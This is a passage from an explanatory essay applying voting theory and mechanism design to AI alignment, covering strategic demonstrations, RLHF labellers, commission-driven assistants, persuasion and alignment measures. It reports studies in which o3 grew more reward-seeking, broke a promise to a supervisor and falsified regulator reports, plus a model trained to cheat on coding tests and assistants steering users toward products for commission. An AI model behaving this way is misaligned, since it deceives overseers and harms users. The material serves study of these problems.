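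The median's protection against misreporting depends on each person having a single favourite temperature and liking others less the further they are from it. Suppose Ben wants 0.6 but prefers 0.2 to 0.5, because he would rather wear a jumper in a cool room than have a lukewarm one. He can report 0, which makes the reports 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the AI chooses 0.2. The median also does not reflect how much people care. If Ann had a medical condition that made warmth dangerous, the AI would still choose 0.5 from truthful reports.

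### Gibbard's theorem applied to demonstrations

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently showed that few rules are strategyproof without such restrictions. If people may have any preferences, a rule that doesn't use chance and can produce at least three outcomes is strategyproof only if the same person always gets their favourite. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. These can be strategyproof only if they are random mixtures of rules that each either let one person choose from a menu or allow only two outcomes. For example, drawing a name from a hat and letting that person decide is strategyproof, but it can never produce a compromise that is everybody's second choice.

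Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem to a robot that watches several people do a task and then acts for all of them. Each person shows the robot one trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The trajectories serve as votes, and the robot's behaviour is the outcome. Unless one person decides or the robot has only two options, someone will sometimes do better by demonstrating something other than what they would do alone.

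Economists have several ways around the theorem, including restricting the preferences people can have, as the median does, and using payments. Fickinger and colleagues use neither, because real tasks often have several very different good solutions and their robot doesn't handle money. They also prove that a widely used family of learning methods can't rely on useful lies being too hard to calculate.

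These methods describe a trajectory by its features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. The robot pools all the demonstrations and finds a reward function under which its own expected feature counts match their average. If there are *N* people, and one of them wants the robot's counts to be *f*, that person should get as close as possible to this target:

*N* × *f* − (the sum of everyone else's counts)

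Ben's exaggerated report came from the same calculation, since 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. Finding the closest possible trajectory is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the task.

An earlier version of the work, also from 2020, tested this on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 steps. Two people taught the robot, and one had reward weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. An honest demonstration was best for that person when the other cared only about the first feature, but a misleading one was better when the other cared only about the third. Both people were simulated, and the strategic one knew the other's demonstration and the robot's learning method, which real users often wouldn't.

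### Demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator

People sometimes benefit directly from a demonstration, as well as from its effect on the robot. Someone who shows a robot how to cook dinner also gets to eat the dinner. Fickinger and colleagues model this by having each person maximise β × (the value to them of their own demonstration) + (the value to them of what the robot does). A larger β gives people less reason to lie, because they lose more by giving a demonstration they don't like.

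Suppose each demonstration is a single choice, worth a whole number from 0 to 10 to the person making it. Demonstrating anything but a favourite lowers their payoff by at least β, and the robot's response can add at most 10 in return. If β is above 10, the person therefore never gains by misreporting, whatever rule the robot uses. The paper's Proposition 2 gives the general threshold for whole-number rewards as *M*, the largest possible reward. Proposition 3 covers rewards that aren't whole numbers, for which the threshold is *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. If *M* is 1 and someone's two best choices are 0.01 apart, β must be above 100.

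The paper applies these limits to demonstrations of any length, with *M* as the largest reward for a single step. That seems too low for longer tasks, because a lie that loses the person 1 unit of reward could change what the robot does at every step. In a 40-step task with rewards of up to 10, β might have to exceed 400. People with two equally good ways to do a task can also choose between them strategically without losing any reward.

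A smaller β can still help. Suppose three people vote on three options, and the system breaks ties at random. One person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for the second and third options. If that person votes honestly, the three options tie, which is worth 1/3 to them on average. They do better by lying and voting for the second option, which then wins and is worth 0.4 to them.

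If each voter also gets the value of whatever they vote for (β = 1), honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. This extra term raises the value a voter's second choice must exceed before they may gain by lying, from 1/3 to the halfway point between 1/3 and the value of their first choice. Proposition 4 shows that, among all preferences whose values add up to 1, the share that a voter might gain by misrepresenting falls from one third to one ninth.

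In the grid world, the strategic person became honest when β was above 100, and the robot's behaviour then served the two people much better overall. This condition would be hard for a real system to meet because, as the earlier paper points out, the weight on the demonstrations falls the more often the robot acts after learning. People would have very little reason to be honest with a household robot that learns from an hour of demonstrations and then works for years.

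Honest demonstrations also leave out information the robot needs. Suppose two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. To learn more, the robot can let people take turns choosing actions, and carry out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. People who want their rewards soon will choose actions in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking.

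The robot gives an action more points the earlier people choose it, then picks its own action at random, with probabilities that depend on the points. In the worst case, the best possible total payoff exceeds the expected total payoff by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of actions. This guarantee is weak, but with a purely random choice the factor could equal the number of actions.

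### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known case of users distorting what a system learned is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to learn about language from the people it talked to. Fickinger and colleagues recount that pranksters trained it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

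Fickinger and colleagues identify several problems with how Tay learned. Its users knew they were training it, and they mostly wanted entertainment, whereas its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person. The users also disagreed among themselves, and the pranksters gained extra influence by sending very extreme tweets and a great many of them. The extreme tweets worked like Ben's report of 1.0, pulling the average further than moderate ones would have.

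They argue that none of this would have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive tweets would have had consequences. That may be true, but their model doesn't quite describe this. Raising β makes people demonstrate what they like doing, and the pranksters seem to have liked writing offensive tweets. People using work accounts would instead be punished for certain statements, sincere or not, which would discourage honest reports of unpopular tastes as well as pranks. Limiting how much any one person could teach Tay would have dealt with the flood of tweets without this drawback.

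### Labellers who want to steer a language model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called labellers compare pairs of answers and the model learns to give answers they would prefer. When labellers disagree, pooling their comparisons gives them an opportunity to gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every other option it beats.

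Suppose four labellers rank answers A, B and C. Two prefer A, two prefer B, and all put C last. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A and B tie at 6. If one of B's supporters claims to prefer C to A, A drops to 5 and B wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that learn each labeller's preferences separately and then combine them. A labeller's payoff from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. A system that maximises the total picks A, which is worth 1/2 to each of them. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her weight on warmth cancels Ben's and the system picks B. Ann's payoff rises to 3/4 and Ben's falls to 0.

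A single labeller who misreports their preferences can greatly reduce the total payoff for a small personal gain. Suppose ten labellers care about accuracy with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Answer A is accurate and humourless, and is worth about 1 in total. Answer B has a trace of humour, worth 0.01 to the eleventh labeller, and is full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, and B's score for emoji is slightly higher than A's for accuracy, the system picks B. The total payoff falls from about 1 to 0.01, and the eleventh labeller gains 0.01.

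The example is extreme because the honest labellers use only a tenth of the permitted scale, while the liar uses all of it. A system that scaled everyone's weights to the same total would be much harder to manipulate to this degree, although Ann's trick shows that moderate lies can work too.

### The price of strategyproofness

Making the system strategyproof can lose just as much value. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, or 9.9 in total. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method must let one labeller decide, choose between two fixed answers, or pick randomly among such rules. Letting one labeller decide yields a total of about 1. Choosing between two fixed answers does no better when there are many possible answers and the shared second choice isn't one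 of the two.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best total payoff. More data doesn't help, because the limit applies even when the system knows exactly what everyone has reported. This is the worst case, and labellers who mostly agree would lose much less.

To do better, they restrict the problem. They assume that the model can adjust every feature of its answers independently, for example making them funnier without making them less formal. Their algorithm then works in four steps:

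1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across the labellers, for every plausible combination of weights.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case score over those medians.

With perfect estimates, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The model makes its answers as funny as it can if the median weight on humour is positive, and avoids humour entirely if the median is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so a labeller who likes humour gains nothing by exaggerating, and pretending to dislike it could only produce less of it. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because each feature has only two possible outcomes.

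The result depends heavily on the assumption that features are independent. This assumption rules out the example of Ann and Ben, in which getting more detail meant giving up all the warmth. Real answers involve many such trade-offs, since a more thorough answer is usually also a longer one.

When the estimates are imperfect, a labeller may still gain a little by lying. If someone likes humour only slightly, random errors could lead the system to estimate that they dislike it, so they have reason to exaggerate. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per labeller, the possible gain is at most proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons also have to cover everything the model might end up doing, because a lie could push it towards unusual behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that exaggerating a preference, unlike reversing it, does not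 weaken their guarantee for the group.

That guarantee limits how far the average payoff can fall below its maximum. The limit is proportional to √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), with a further factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. Going from 10 labellers to 100 without increasing the second term would require 100 times as many comparisons from each labeller.

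The first term also relies on the proof's doubtful assumption that the median of many labellers' weights approaches their average. This is true if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. Suppose two thirds of labellers like humour slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and one third hate it, with a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the model is as funny as possible, although the average is about −0.27. Adding more labellers with the same mix of opinions doesn't close the gap. Using the median limits the influence of labellers who exaggerate their preferences, but also of those whose preferences really are strong.

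The paper is entirely theoretical. The experiments by Zhang et al. and Fickinger et al. used simulated players, so they did not measure how often people mislead learning systems. Some people will do it for fun, as they did with Tay. That case doesn't establish how many labellers would do it to shift a model's politics or style, and each labeller gains less from lying when thousands of others are also giving feedback.

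### Paying for honest answers

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without restricting people's preferences so tightly. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the harm their report does to everyone else. Suppose Ann's and Ben's payoffs are in dollars. If Ann lies and the system picks answer B, Ben loses the $0.50 he would have had from A. Ann must pay that amount, which leaves her with $0.75 − $0.50 = $0.25. If she is honest, the system picks A and she pays nothing, so she keeps $0.50.

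Honest people may have to pay as well. Without Ben, the system would have picked answer B for Ann, so his honest report costs her $0.25 and he has to pay that amount. Charging labellers would be odd, since they expect to earn money for their work. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several recent attempts to adapt VCG payments to RLHF, but consider payments impractical in many real applications. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so the dollar values may be a poor guide to how much each person cares.

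Many paid labellers may have no interest in steering the model and may instead be tempted to answer quickly without reading carefully. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, therefore model labellers as agents who choose both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. A payment scheme has to address both choices, because a labeller who hasn't read the answers has no honest opinion to report.

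## Designer, user and assistant with conflicting interests

Users can pull an assistant away from what its designer wants by misreporting their preferences. The designer can make the assistant act against users' wishes far more easily, because the designer chooses its objective. In the travel-site example from the discussion of inverse reward design, an assistant that understood its designer perfectly cost the customer $30. A model of such cases needs three parties: a designer who sets the assistant's objective, the assistant that pursues it, and a user who decides whether to rely on the assistant.

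### Commissions and the option to leave

Suppose the designer chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the assistant recommends whatever scores highest on:

(1 − *w*) × user's benefit + *w* × designer's profit

The assistant shares the user's payoff if *w* is 0, as in CIRL, and the designer's payoff if *w* is 1.

In an illustrative case, product A is worth 10 to the user and pays the designer no commission, while product B is worth 7 to the user and pays the designer 4. An assistant that puts weight *w* on the designer's profit and 1 − *w* on the user's payoff scores A at 10(1 − *w*) and B at 7(1 − *w*) + 4*w*. It recommends B when 4*w* is more than 3(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 3/7 (about 0.43). At a weight of 0.45, the assistant therefore recommends the product that is worse for the user, even though it puts more weight on the user's payoff than on the designer's profit.

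The user's option to leave limits the harm but does not remove it. Suppose the designer also earns a subscription fee of 1 from each user who stays. A user whose best alternative is worth 6 will stay even if they know they will get B, because B is worth 7 to them. The designer then earns 5, and the user loses 3 compared with A. A user whose best alternative is worth 8 will leave if they expect B, so the designer does better to keep *w* below 3/7, which makes the assistant recommend A, and earn the fee of 1.

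Even the second user isn't fully protected. If the assistant makes many recommendations and the user judges it by the average, the designer can have it recommend B two thirds of the time. The user then averages (10 + 7 + 7)/3 = 8, no worse than leaving, and the designer averages about 3.67. The designer could do slightly better by always recommending B and passing 1 of the commission on to the user, who would again get 8.

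Users usually can't see *w*. Suppose a user has an alternative worth 8 and thinks that a share *q* of assistants recommend A and the rest recommend B. The user then expects 7 + 3*q* from relying on an assistant, and will keep using one as long as *q* is at least 1/3. Dishonest designers can then keep their customers because of the honest designers' good reputation.

### When the assistant controls what the user knows

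So far the user has known what each product is worth. But people often consult an assistant because they don't know, which gives the designer another way to profit. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow proposed a model of this called Bayesian persuasion. As *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) summarises it, an informed sender commits to a rule for what to reveal before the receiver acts. The receiver knows the rule and draws the right conclusions from each message.

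Suppose A is worth 10 to everyone, while B is worth 12 to the 30 percent of users it suits and 7 to the rest. Users can't tell which group they belong to, but the assistant can. Without advice, B is worth 8.5 on average, so everyone buys A. A user will switch to B only if they are at least 60 percent sure it suits them, since 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10.

The designer's best rule is to recommend B to the 30 percent of users it suits and to two sevenths of the rest, which adds another 20 percent of all users. Half of all users then hear "B suits you", and this is true for 60 percent of them, which is just enough for them to follow the advice.

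| Assistant's rule | Share told to buy B | User's average benefit | Designer's average commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Always tell the truth | 30% | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Best for the designer | 50% | 10 | 2 |

Under the designer's best rule, it is always reasonable for users to follow the advice. On average, they are no better or worse off than they would be without the assistant, so they have no reason to leave. The designer gets all the value of the assistant's information.

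The result depends on the designer committing to the rule, which distinguishes this model from cheap talk. If the designer could change the rule once people trusted it, the assistant would recommend B to everyone, people would learn to ignore it, and the commissions would stop. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, argue that releasing a language model is such a commitment, because the developer fixes its weights before anyone uses it. They expect cheap talk to become a better description as AI agents change more over time.

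### Several principals and one agent

An assistant may also have several principals, each of whom pays it. Economists call this common agency, and B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston developed the theory in the 1980s. Each principal offers the agent a payment that depends on what the agent does, and the agent chooses the action it prefers given all the offers.

Suppose *w* is 1/2, so the assistant ranks products by the user's benefit plus the commission. The seller of A makes 5 on each sale and the seller of B makes 6, and both can now offer commissions. B's seller can raise B's score to at most 7 + 6 = 13. A's seller can match that by paying 3, so the user still gets A. But A's seller now pays for a recommendation it would otherwise have got for free, and it may raise its price to make up for this.

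The result is different if B's seller makes 9 on each sale. A's score can't go above 10 + 5 = 15, and B's seller can match that by paying 8. The user gets B, although A is worth more to them. Each seller can pay to change the outcome, but the user affects it only through the weight that the designer puts on their benefit.

### Competition between misaligned assistants

Competing interests can also help the user. Collina and colleagues study a user, Alice, who can consult several assistants, none of which shares her payoff. Each assistant's provider cares about what Alice finally does, and commits to a rule for how the assistant converses. Alice knows these rules and responds as well as she can.

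Their condition is that some weighted average of the assistants' payoffs, plus a constant, comes within ε of Alice's payoff for every action and every state of the world. No single assistant's payoff has to be close to hers. They give the example of a doctor choosing between drugs with the help of assistants that the drug-makers sponsor. Suppose there are two drugs, and each assistant's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 4 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 2, whichever drug the doctor picks. Subtracting the constant 2 leaves the patient's benefit, which is the doctor's payoff, so ε is 0.

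When the condition holds, Alice's payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. The proof is simplest when Alice evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the best one:

1. Suppose Alice's payoff were more than 2ε below what an aligned assistant would give her.
2. Any provider could then switch to the aligned assistant's rule, and Alice would choose that provider.
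3. In equilibrium no provider wants to switch, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one.
4. The weighted average of their payoffs must therefore also be at least as high in the current outcome.
5. That average is within ε of Alice's payoff (apart from the constant), so she can't prefer the aligned outcome by more than 2ε, which contradicts the first step.

The same limit applies when Alice talks to all the assistants, provided that an aligned one could have taught her the best action.

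Having several advisers isn't enough to help a decision-maker if the advisers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor wants convictions and the defence wants acquittals, but each also cares somewhat about the truth, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each assumes that the other will stay silent, the prosecutor's best plan is to reveal nothing, because the judge will convict anyway, and the defence's best plan is to present every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then gets 5/3 on average, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either side.

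This plan no longer makes sense once the prosecutor takes the defence into account. The prosecutor gets 2/3 on average when the defence misleads the judge, but would get 4/3 by revealing the truth, in which case the judge gets 2.

The condition is harder to meet than the drug example suggests, because competition doesn't cancel interests that the providers share. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe rest, which nobody sells. The average of the assistants' payoffs now adds 2 to the doctor's payoff for each drug and nothing for rest. Even with the best constant, this average is off by 1, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2. Suppose rest is worth 10, either drug is worth 9, and the doctor would otherwise pick a drug at random. Neither assistant has a reason to tell the doctor that rest is better, since each gets 9 + 2 = 11 on average from keeping quiet and 10 from speaking up.

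Collina and colleagues tested how often an average comes close to a user's payoff. They had a language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios under each of 100 variations of a prompt, with the original prompt standing in for the user. The best weighted average had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single variation. With film ratings, where real people's average ratings stood in for the user, the reduction was about 71 percent, but a simple average did worse than the best single variation. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any single model.

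These tests measure the typical error, whereas the theorem depends on the largest one. The variations were also attempts at roughly the same goal, and their errors could cancel out, but real companies' commercial interests may not. In small simulated markets with up to six assistants, Alice always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and she usually gained significantly when a second assistant was added.

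The theory also makes the strong assumption that Alice knows every provider's rule and reasons perfectly. Collina and colleagues prove another version for a user who reports her honest estimates in each round and usually picks the best option. This version needs extra assumptions about how her information overlaps with the assistants', and its guarantee takes effect very slowly. With two options, getting her estimates within 0.1 of the right values (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 90 percent probability could take 60 trillion rounds by the paper's formula. Real conversations would probably settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that.

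### Training an assistant to serve both sides

The designer could also train the assistant to look for outcomes that are good for both itself and the user. *GTAlign*, whose example of vague and detailed questions came up earlier, does this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. Before answering, the model writes a table of payoffs for itself and the user, with a row for each kind of question the user might ask and a column for each kind of reply. It picks the combination with the highest joint welfare and answers accordingly.

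The paper calls its example a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating. But it also describes the outcome in which both get 3 as the best for both. If neither could get more than 3, neither would have a reason to leave that outcome, and the problem would be one of coordination.

Joint welfare is √(*U* × *L*), where *U* is the user's welfare and *L* is the assistant's. Half of *U* depends on the quality of the answer, and the other half depends on how short the answer and reasoning are. *L* depends on quality, length and whether the model wrote and solved its payoff table properly. Welfare of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other gives a joint score of 0.3, while 0.5 for each gives 0.5, so training favours balance.

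Training on joint welfare raised it by an average of 7.2 percent over the best alternative. Three human raters gave the resulting model 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for a version that only imitated good examples. However, the paper's figures for the user's welfare alone look different:

| Task | Trained on user's welfare | Trained on assistant's welfare | Trained on joint welfare |
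|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.378 | 0.303 | 0.417 |
| Writing | 0.472 | 0.261 | 0.465 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.735 | 0.561 | 0.656 |
| Safety | 0.751 | 0.531 | 0.622 |

On three of the four tasks, users were better off with a model trained only for them. The human raters didn't see that model's answers, so the study can't show which of the two models people would prefer.

*GTAlign* also shows how a provider could change the assistant's behaviour without retraining it, by pausing the model after it writes its payoff table, editing the numbers and letting it continue. The edits can reflect how the provider charges. Long answers cost the provider money under a flat subscription, but they cost the customer money and earn the provider more when customers pay by the word. In the paper's example, charging the user for length makes the model answer directly instead of asking a clarifying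 question.

The paper warns that a provider could edit the table to favour itself, but offers two reassurances. First, an explicit table is easier to audit than a hidden bias, provided that somebody outside the company is allowed to see it. Second, joint welfare falls to zero if the user gets nothing. But it also falls to zero if the other side gets nothing, so if *L* were the designer's commission, the formula would protect the designer's profit as firmly as it protects the user. Product A would score √(10 × 0) = 0 and product B would score √(7 × 4) = 5.3, so the assistant would recommend B. It would even choose a product worth 1 to the user over A if that product paid a commission of 1.

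### Whose objective counts

An assistant that recommends B is doing what its designer wants, so whether it is misaligned depends on whose objective is the standard. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that calling a system aligned requires saying for whom. LaCroix separates three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, a lack of information about what the system is doing, and disagreement among the people it affects. Fixing one doesn't fix the others. In the commission example, the designer could specify the objective perfectly and publish all the code, and the assistant would still recommend B.

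LaCroix uses predictive policing to show how the three interact. Old arrest records are a poor proxy for crime, and they also hide what the developers, the police and the people in the data each know. The communities most affected have the least chance to correct the system, so in practice their interests count for less. LaCroix concludes that alignment is more a problem of governance than of engineering, and that institutions have to decide what counts as aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices. This is plainly right for the choice of *w*, because no training method can determine how much of a customer's benefit a company may trade for profit. It is less convincing for mistakes like the vacuum robot's, where everyone agrees on the goal.

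AI companies publish rules on whose instructions prevail. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. It also tells the model not to treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then to users, though this isn't a strict ranking. Operators may restrict or adjust what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

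Both companies therefore promise to give their own profit little weight, but they leave operators considerable freedom. A shop that builds its assistant on one of these models could probably have it suggest B first, but couldn't properly have it claim that B is better for the customer when it isn't. An assistant that praises B truthfully but never mentions A falls between these cases, and that omission alone leaves the user 3 worse off.

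### Whom trained models serve

A company's published rules state what it intends, but training may produce something else. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, so a model could learn to seek high scores instead of serving the user or the company. The same outputs usually achieve both, so it is hard to tell which the model is aiming for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

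The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'. They used training to instil these beliefs because a model that read them in a prompt might not believe them, or might recognise that it was being tested.

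They applied this to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its preference between users and OpenAI's leadership stayed small and changed much less.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed it to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

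| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the model believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model's honesty therefore depended mostly on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

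The longer paper on this work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes several checks of the method. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The researchers also trained models to please one particular party, and the method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues think its training was too weak to overcome habits such as putting OpenAI's policies above users' requests.

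The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and safety training might have changed the behaviour before release. They still show a limitation of the three-party model, which assumes that the assistant acts on the weight its designer chose. A designer could choose *w* = 0 and still get an assistant that recommends whatever its graders rewarded during training.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve language models whose instructions favoured a sponsor. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) to the user's message removed the sponsor's advantage in every model. The models evidently had the information to give neutral advice and would give it when a user asked in the right way.

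In the persuasion example, a user who could get a truthful comparison would receive the full 10.6, and the designer's commission would fall from 2 to 1.2. But a user has to suspect a bias before trying to counter it, and an operator could instruct the assistant to resist requests for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, which it doesn't expect better-informed users or comparison sites to deal with.

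### Do reputation and competition protect users?

Companies can reply that an assistant that gives bad advice will lose its customers. The commission example shows when this is enough to deter bad advice. Take the user whose alternative is worth 8, and suppose the designer values each round at 90 percent of the one before. Honest advice earns the subscription fee of 1 every round, for a discounted total of 10. Recommending B earns 5 per round until the user notices and leaves. If the user has a chance *d* of noticing each round, the expected discounted total is 5/(1 − 0.9(1 − *d*)).

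When *d* is 10 percent, recommending B is worth about 26, far more than honesty. Honesty is worth more only if the user notices more than 44 percent of the time. A designer who values the next round at 99 percent of this one would be honest if *d* were above about 4 percent. Reputation therefore works best for companies that plan far ahead and for advice that users can check. Someone who buys B gets a decent product and may never find out that A was better. A user whose alternative is worth 6 won't leave even after finding out, so reputation doesn't protect them.

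Competition gives users better alternatives when they can see *w*. If two companies offer the same assistant, each can win the other's customers by choosing a lower weight, until both recommend A. If users can't see *w*, a company that lowers it loses commissions and gains no customers. The simulated markets of Collina and colleagues don't have this problem because Alice knows exactly how each assistant will behave.

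Users also lose something by leaving, because an assistant that remembers years of their preferences is hard to replace. If switching lowers the user's payoff by 1.5, an alternative worth 8 is worth only 6.5, and the user will put up with B. The company decides how much the assistant remembers and how easily users can take that record elsewhere, so it has some control over the threat of users leaving, which is supposed to discipline it.

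The most serious problem is an interest that all the companies share. If every assistant's payoff rises with the time people spend using it, so does every weighted average of those payoffs, and competition can't cancel out that shared interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats this as a conflict of interest like that of a trustee who profits from a client's decisions. A developer who wants to keep users engaged also controls the assistant's training, personality and memory. Even if each answer looks helpful by itself, the assistant may over time shift what users want towards things it can easily supply, and those users would then see no reason to leave.

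On this account, correcting the assistant's answers isn't enough, because the developer still has the same interest, which will influence its next decision. The paper proposes that developers owe users a duty of loyalty. It also proposes independent reviews of how developers train and evaluate their assistants, and written reasons whenever a developer puts engagement ahead of users' interests. In the commission example, such a review would let someone outside the company examine *w*, which customers can't do themselves.

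## Measuring how far two players' payoffs agree

A reviewer who could examine an assistant's training would still need a way to measure how far its payoff is from the customer's. Each model so far uses its own measure, such as the robot's bias in the off-switch game or the congruence between a worker and an employer, and these measures have no meaning outside the models that define them. A general measure would place any game on a scale from a team game, in which the players share a payoff, to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

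Such a measure can't simply compare payoffs outcome by outcome, because the zero point and the scale of a payoff are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 to a person. A robot that values them at 0, 10 and 20 would make the same choices as the person, even between gambles. A robot that values them at 2, 1 and 0 would want the opposite. Yet the agreeing robot's numbers differ from the person's by 27 in total, and the opposed robot's by only 4. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about reward functions. (The bias in the off-switch game isn't a harmless shift of the zero point, because the robot adds it only to the value of acting.)

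### Two cars and their passengers

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposes measures for situations in which several people each hand a task to an AI agent and the agents affect each other. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road, and either route is worse if both cars take it.

| First car, second car | First car's payoff | Second car's payoff | First passenger's payoff | Second passenger's payoff |
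|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it. The passengers then get 2.5 on average, but they would get 5 if the first car took the beachfront, which its passenger prefers.

Sourbut and colleagues separate problems of control, between an agent and its principal, from problems of cooperation among the agents. Both kinds can come from poor alignment or from poor capability. A car may take the wrong road because it wants something its passenger doesn't, or because it can't work out the best route. Two cars may cause a jam because both want the autobahn to themselves, or because they can't communicate well enough to avoid it. That makes four things to measure, and the paper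 sets five requirements for the measures:

1. They can occur in any combination, so that a capable agent may be badly aligned and an aligned one incapable.
2. An agent and its principal score 1 for alignment only if their preferences are identical, and 0 only if they are opposite. A group scores 1 only if all its members have identical preferences.
3. Fully capable agents achieve the highest total payoff for themselves, and also for their principals if each agent is fully aligned with its own.
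4. If a group is fully aligned, some outcome gives every member their best possible payoff.
5. Rewriting payoffs without changing anyone's preferences doesn't change the individual measures, and rewriting them without changing the group's preferences doesn't change the collective ones.

### From correlation to an alignment score

To measure individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues subtract a constant from each payoff, which fixes the zero, and divide by a measure of size, which fixes the scale. The score is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's adjusted payoff and the principal's. Several choices of constant and size would meet the requirements. In their experiments, they use the mean over all outcomes as the constant and the square root of the sum of squares as the size.

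Each adjusted payoff is then a list of numbers with mean 0 and length 1. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the correlation *r* between the payoffs. The squared distance between the lists is therefore 1 + 1 − 2*r*, and:

individual alignment = 1 − ½√(2 − 2*r*) = 1 − √((1 − *r*)/2)

| Correlation | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
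| Alignment score | 0 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1 |

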